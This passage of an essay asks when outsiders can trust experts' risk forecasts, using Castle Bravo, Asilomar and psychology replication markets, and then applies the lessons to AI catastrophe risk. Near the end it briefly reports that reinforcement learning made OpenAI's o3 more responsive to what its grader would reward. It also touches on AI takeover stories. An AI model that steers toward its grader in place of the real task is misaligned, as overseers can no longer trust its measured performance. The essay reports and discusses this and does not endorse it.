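Eight years later, weapons designers at Los Alamos made a mistake of this kind. In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, they detonated a hydrogen bomb with a new solid fuel at Bikini Atoll. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives roughly 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. About 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers knew would take part in the reaction. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to contribute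 almost nothing, but the fast neutrons in the explosion split it too and produced more fuel.

Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and contaminated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Wellerstein, in an earlier post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), calls it the greatest single radiological disaster in American history. No prominent expert had predicted a yield that high. An outsider couldn't have known about the lithium, but one who learned that the United States had never tested a hydrogen bomb with this kind of fuel could have asked for a much larger safety zone.

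The two calculations came from the same small community, and Bravo's designers had more experience. But the question about the atmosphere was easier in one respect, because the physicists only had to show that energy gains stayed below losses. They could therefore choose the more dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Bravo's designers had to predict the actual yield, and they got it wrong because they treated one ingredient as inert. An insider who gives an upper limit based on worst-case assumptions deserves more trust than one who gives a best estimate, provided that the list of assumptions is complete.

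### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread cancer. Nobody knew, and Berg postponed the experiment.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying experiments. They acknowledged that the risks were potential and that nobody had demonstrated them. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California. They replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments that might be more dangerous. For riskier experiments, researchers would use weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside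 a laboratory.

Biologists dissented in both directions. James Watson, who had co-discovered the structure of DNA and signed the 1974 letter, soon decided the fuss was unjustified. Erwin Chargaff, another pioneer of DNA research, thought the precautions were far too weak and that nobody had the right to release new forms of life that could never be recalled.

Watson was closer to the truth about the hazard. Researchers found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very hard to turn into anything dangerous. In one test, mice given bacteria containing the DNA of a mouse virus were much less likely to become infected than mice exposed to the virus itself. The US government began to relax its rules in 1979, and by 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria. No known epidemic has come from this kind of experiment.

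This doesn't prove that the alarm was a mistake. Berg and his colleagues never claimed that a disaster was likely, and they couldn't have known how small the danger was without the tests that followed. The precautions may also have prevented an accident, though they were later relaxed without disaster, which suggests that they weren't preventing many.

An outsider in 1974 could have seen that the scientists were acting against their immediate interests by halting their own experiments in a highly competitive field. That made their warning more credible than the same warning from a rival discipline would have been. She might also have suspected that they were trying to prevent politicians from imposing stricter rules. Either way, she could have deferred to them on whether to pause for a few months without judging how likely an epidemic was.

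### Psychology's replication crisis

In the early 2010s, psychologists began to worry that many published findings in their field were false and set out to repeat the experiments. This gave researchers better evidence than anecdotes, because they could test whether insiders could predict which findings would replicate.

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (2015), Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues gave psychologists $100 each to bet on whether 44 findings from three leading journals would replicate. Each contract paid $1 if a new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original, and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 30 cents implied a probability of about 30%. Of the 41 replications completed in time, 16 succeeded.

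If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the market predicted 29 of the 41 correctly, or 71%. Someone who always bet on failure would have been right 61% of the time, so the traders had a modest advantage. In a survey before trading, the same people's average answer was right only 58% of the time, and this fell to 50% when Dreber and colleagues gave more weight to people who rated their own expertise highly.

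*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these results with those of three similar projects, for a total of 103 findings in psychology, economics and other social sciences. The markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%. Since 49% of the findings replicated, always giving the same answer would have been right only about half the time. The traders were too optimistic, expecting 63% of the findings to replicate.

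The optimism seems to be consistent. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known experiments on social behaviour and decision making. The market forecast was that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. Someone who had subtracted the 14 points of excess optimism that Gordon and colleagues found would have predicted 56%. Prices correlated less strongly with outcomes than in the combined data (0.43 compared with 0.58). A senator could therefore defer to such a market on which findings are less likely to replicate, and correct its estimate of how many will fail.

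The largest project of this kind, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, found similar accuracy. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated, and that two methods of collecting people's forecasts were right 76% and 78% of the time by their best measures. The underlying study, *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, gives lower typical accuracies of 73% and 68% on 37 replications. The New York Times (2026) reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time on a larger set of 132.

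Some of this skill may not require expertise. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), 233 people without a doctorate in psychology were right about 59% of the time when given a description of each finding, and 67% when also told how strong the original evidence was. The second figure is close to the researchers' accuracy in surveys, although the two groups didn't judge all the same findings. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, a simple rule based only on the original *p*-value (how often chance alone would produce a result at least that strong) was right 76% of the time, compared with 69% for a market.

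The insiders lost most of their advantage when they had no earlier result to look at. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that 39 participants could forecast the results of 22 new hypotheses, though a test this small could easily have missed a moderate skill. Much of what researchers knew about replication may have come from judging the strength of existing evidence, which outsiders can also learn to do.

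Even a good forecast was a poor substitute for running the replication. Dreber and colleagues estimate that a typical finding in their sample had a 56% chance of being true after its first publication. A successful replication raised this to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%.

Psychologists were wrong in one sense, because their leading journals had published all these findings as discoveries. But when researchers asked them privately and paid them for accuracy, many turned out to have doubted the right findings. An outsider who read only the journals would have missed those doubts.

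### Comparing the cases

| Case | How insiders did | Feedback | Independent checks | Incentives | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear energy | Wrong in 1933, corrected in 1939 | None, then within weeks | Rival laboratories in several countries | Reputation for caution | Is it possible? |
| Early AI | Too early by decades | Ten-year deadlines | Mostly critics from outside | Promises attracted funding | When will it happen? |
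| Continental drift | Mostly wrong for 50 years | Almost none until the 1960s | Many countries, but little data from the sea floor | Careers built on fixed continents | Did it happen? |
| Igniting the atmosphere | Right | None before the test | None outside the secret project | Wanted the bomb, but would have died too | Can it exceed a limit? |
| Castle Bravo | Too low by more than half | Immediate, but after the harm | Few, because of secrecy | Pressure for a usable weapon | How large will it be? |
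| Recombinant DNA | Right to test, hazard smaller than feared | Months to years | Many laboratories | Warning delayed their own work | How dangerous is it? |
| Replication in psychology | Right about 73% of the time in markets | Usually months | Separate teams repeated the experiments | Paid for accuracy | Which findings will hold up? |

Fast feedback was more closely associated with correcting mistakes quickly than with being right at first. Physicists dropped their doubts about the chain reaction within months, while geologists took half a century to change their minds. The main difference was that physicists could run the decisive experiment right away. Insiders also did better at comparing things or setting limits than at estimating dates or sizes.

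Independent checks helped where they existed, but the atmosphere calculation was right even though nobody outside the project checked it. As a rough pattern, insiders whose funding depended on exciting promises made the worst forecasts of dates, while those paid for accuracy did reasonably well.

Seven cases are far too few to establish any of this. Suppose four features had nothing to do with whether insiders were right, and each matched the outcome in each case only as often as a coin toss would. A given feature would still have a 12.5% chance of lining up with the outcomes, in either direction, in at least six of the seven cases, and the chance that at least one of the four would do so is about 41%. The grades are also debatable. Rutherford was right if one keeps his qualification, and someone who thinks the biologists caused a needless panic would mark them as wrong. Changing two of the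 seven grades would destroy most patterns.

### Where AI resembles them

Questions about how current models behave most resemble replication in psychology, because there are many of them, the answers arrive within months, and separate teams can repeat the tests. AI companies could run markets on whether a safety result will hold up in the next model, and let staff trade anonymously. Psychologists' experience suggests that staff would know more than their companies publish, but would still be too optimistic.

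The question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe is more like the question of nuclear energy in 1933 than in 1939. Worried researchers have a general idea of how things could go wrong, as Szilard had of how a chain reaction could work, but nobody has named a measurement that would settle the question in a few weeks. Some of their details are probably as mistaken as his paired neutrons. That is a good reason to doubt any particular story about how AI takes over, but Wegener's critics refuted his mechanism for continental drift and wrongly thought they had refuted drift itself. Wegener, however, could point to fossils on both sides of an ocean, and there is no equally direct evidence that an AI catastrophe is coming.

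Simon's mistake is a reason to distrust AI researchers' dates, and the same error appears in some recent forecasts of AI's effects on ordinary work. But a senator who added 30 years to every forecast date because of Simon would also be wrong, since AI has lately passed well-defined tests sooner than insiders expected.

An AI company would reassure her most if it could follow Konopinski, Marvin and Teller and show that its next model couldn't cause a catastrophe, even in the worst case for every uncertain assumption. A company may be able to do this for a weak model by showing that it lacks the necessary abilities. For a system more capable than people, the argument would have to cover the system's goals, and nobody has a theory of those comparable to the physics of colliding nuclei.

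Without such a limit, developers are closer to the designers of Castle Bravo. They can often predict how well a larger model will perform, but they may be wrong about an ingredient they think they understand. Reinforcement learning was meant to make OpenAI's o3 better at its tasks, but Højmark and colleagues found that it also made the model much more responsive to what its grader would reward.

The biologists who warned about their own recombinant DNA research in 1974 are the most encouraging comparison, because they paused, ran tests and then relaxed the restrictions. Hinton and Bengio have likewise warned about their own life's work. But the biologists could weaken their bacteria before testing them, and tests on a weakened AI system may not show how a strong one would behave. Few companies were waiting to sell the biologists' results, either. The pause on the riskiest experiments lasted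 about seven months, and it held partly because most of the researchers depended on a few public funders who supported it.
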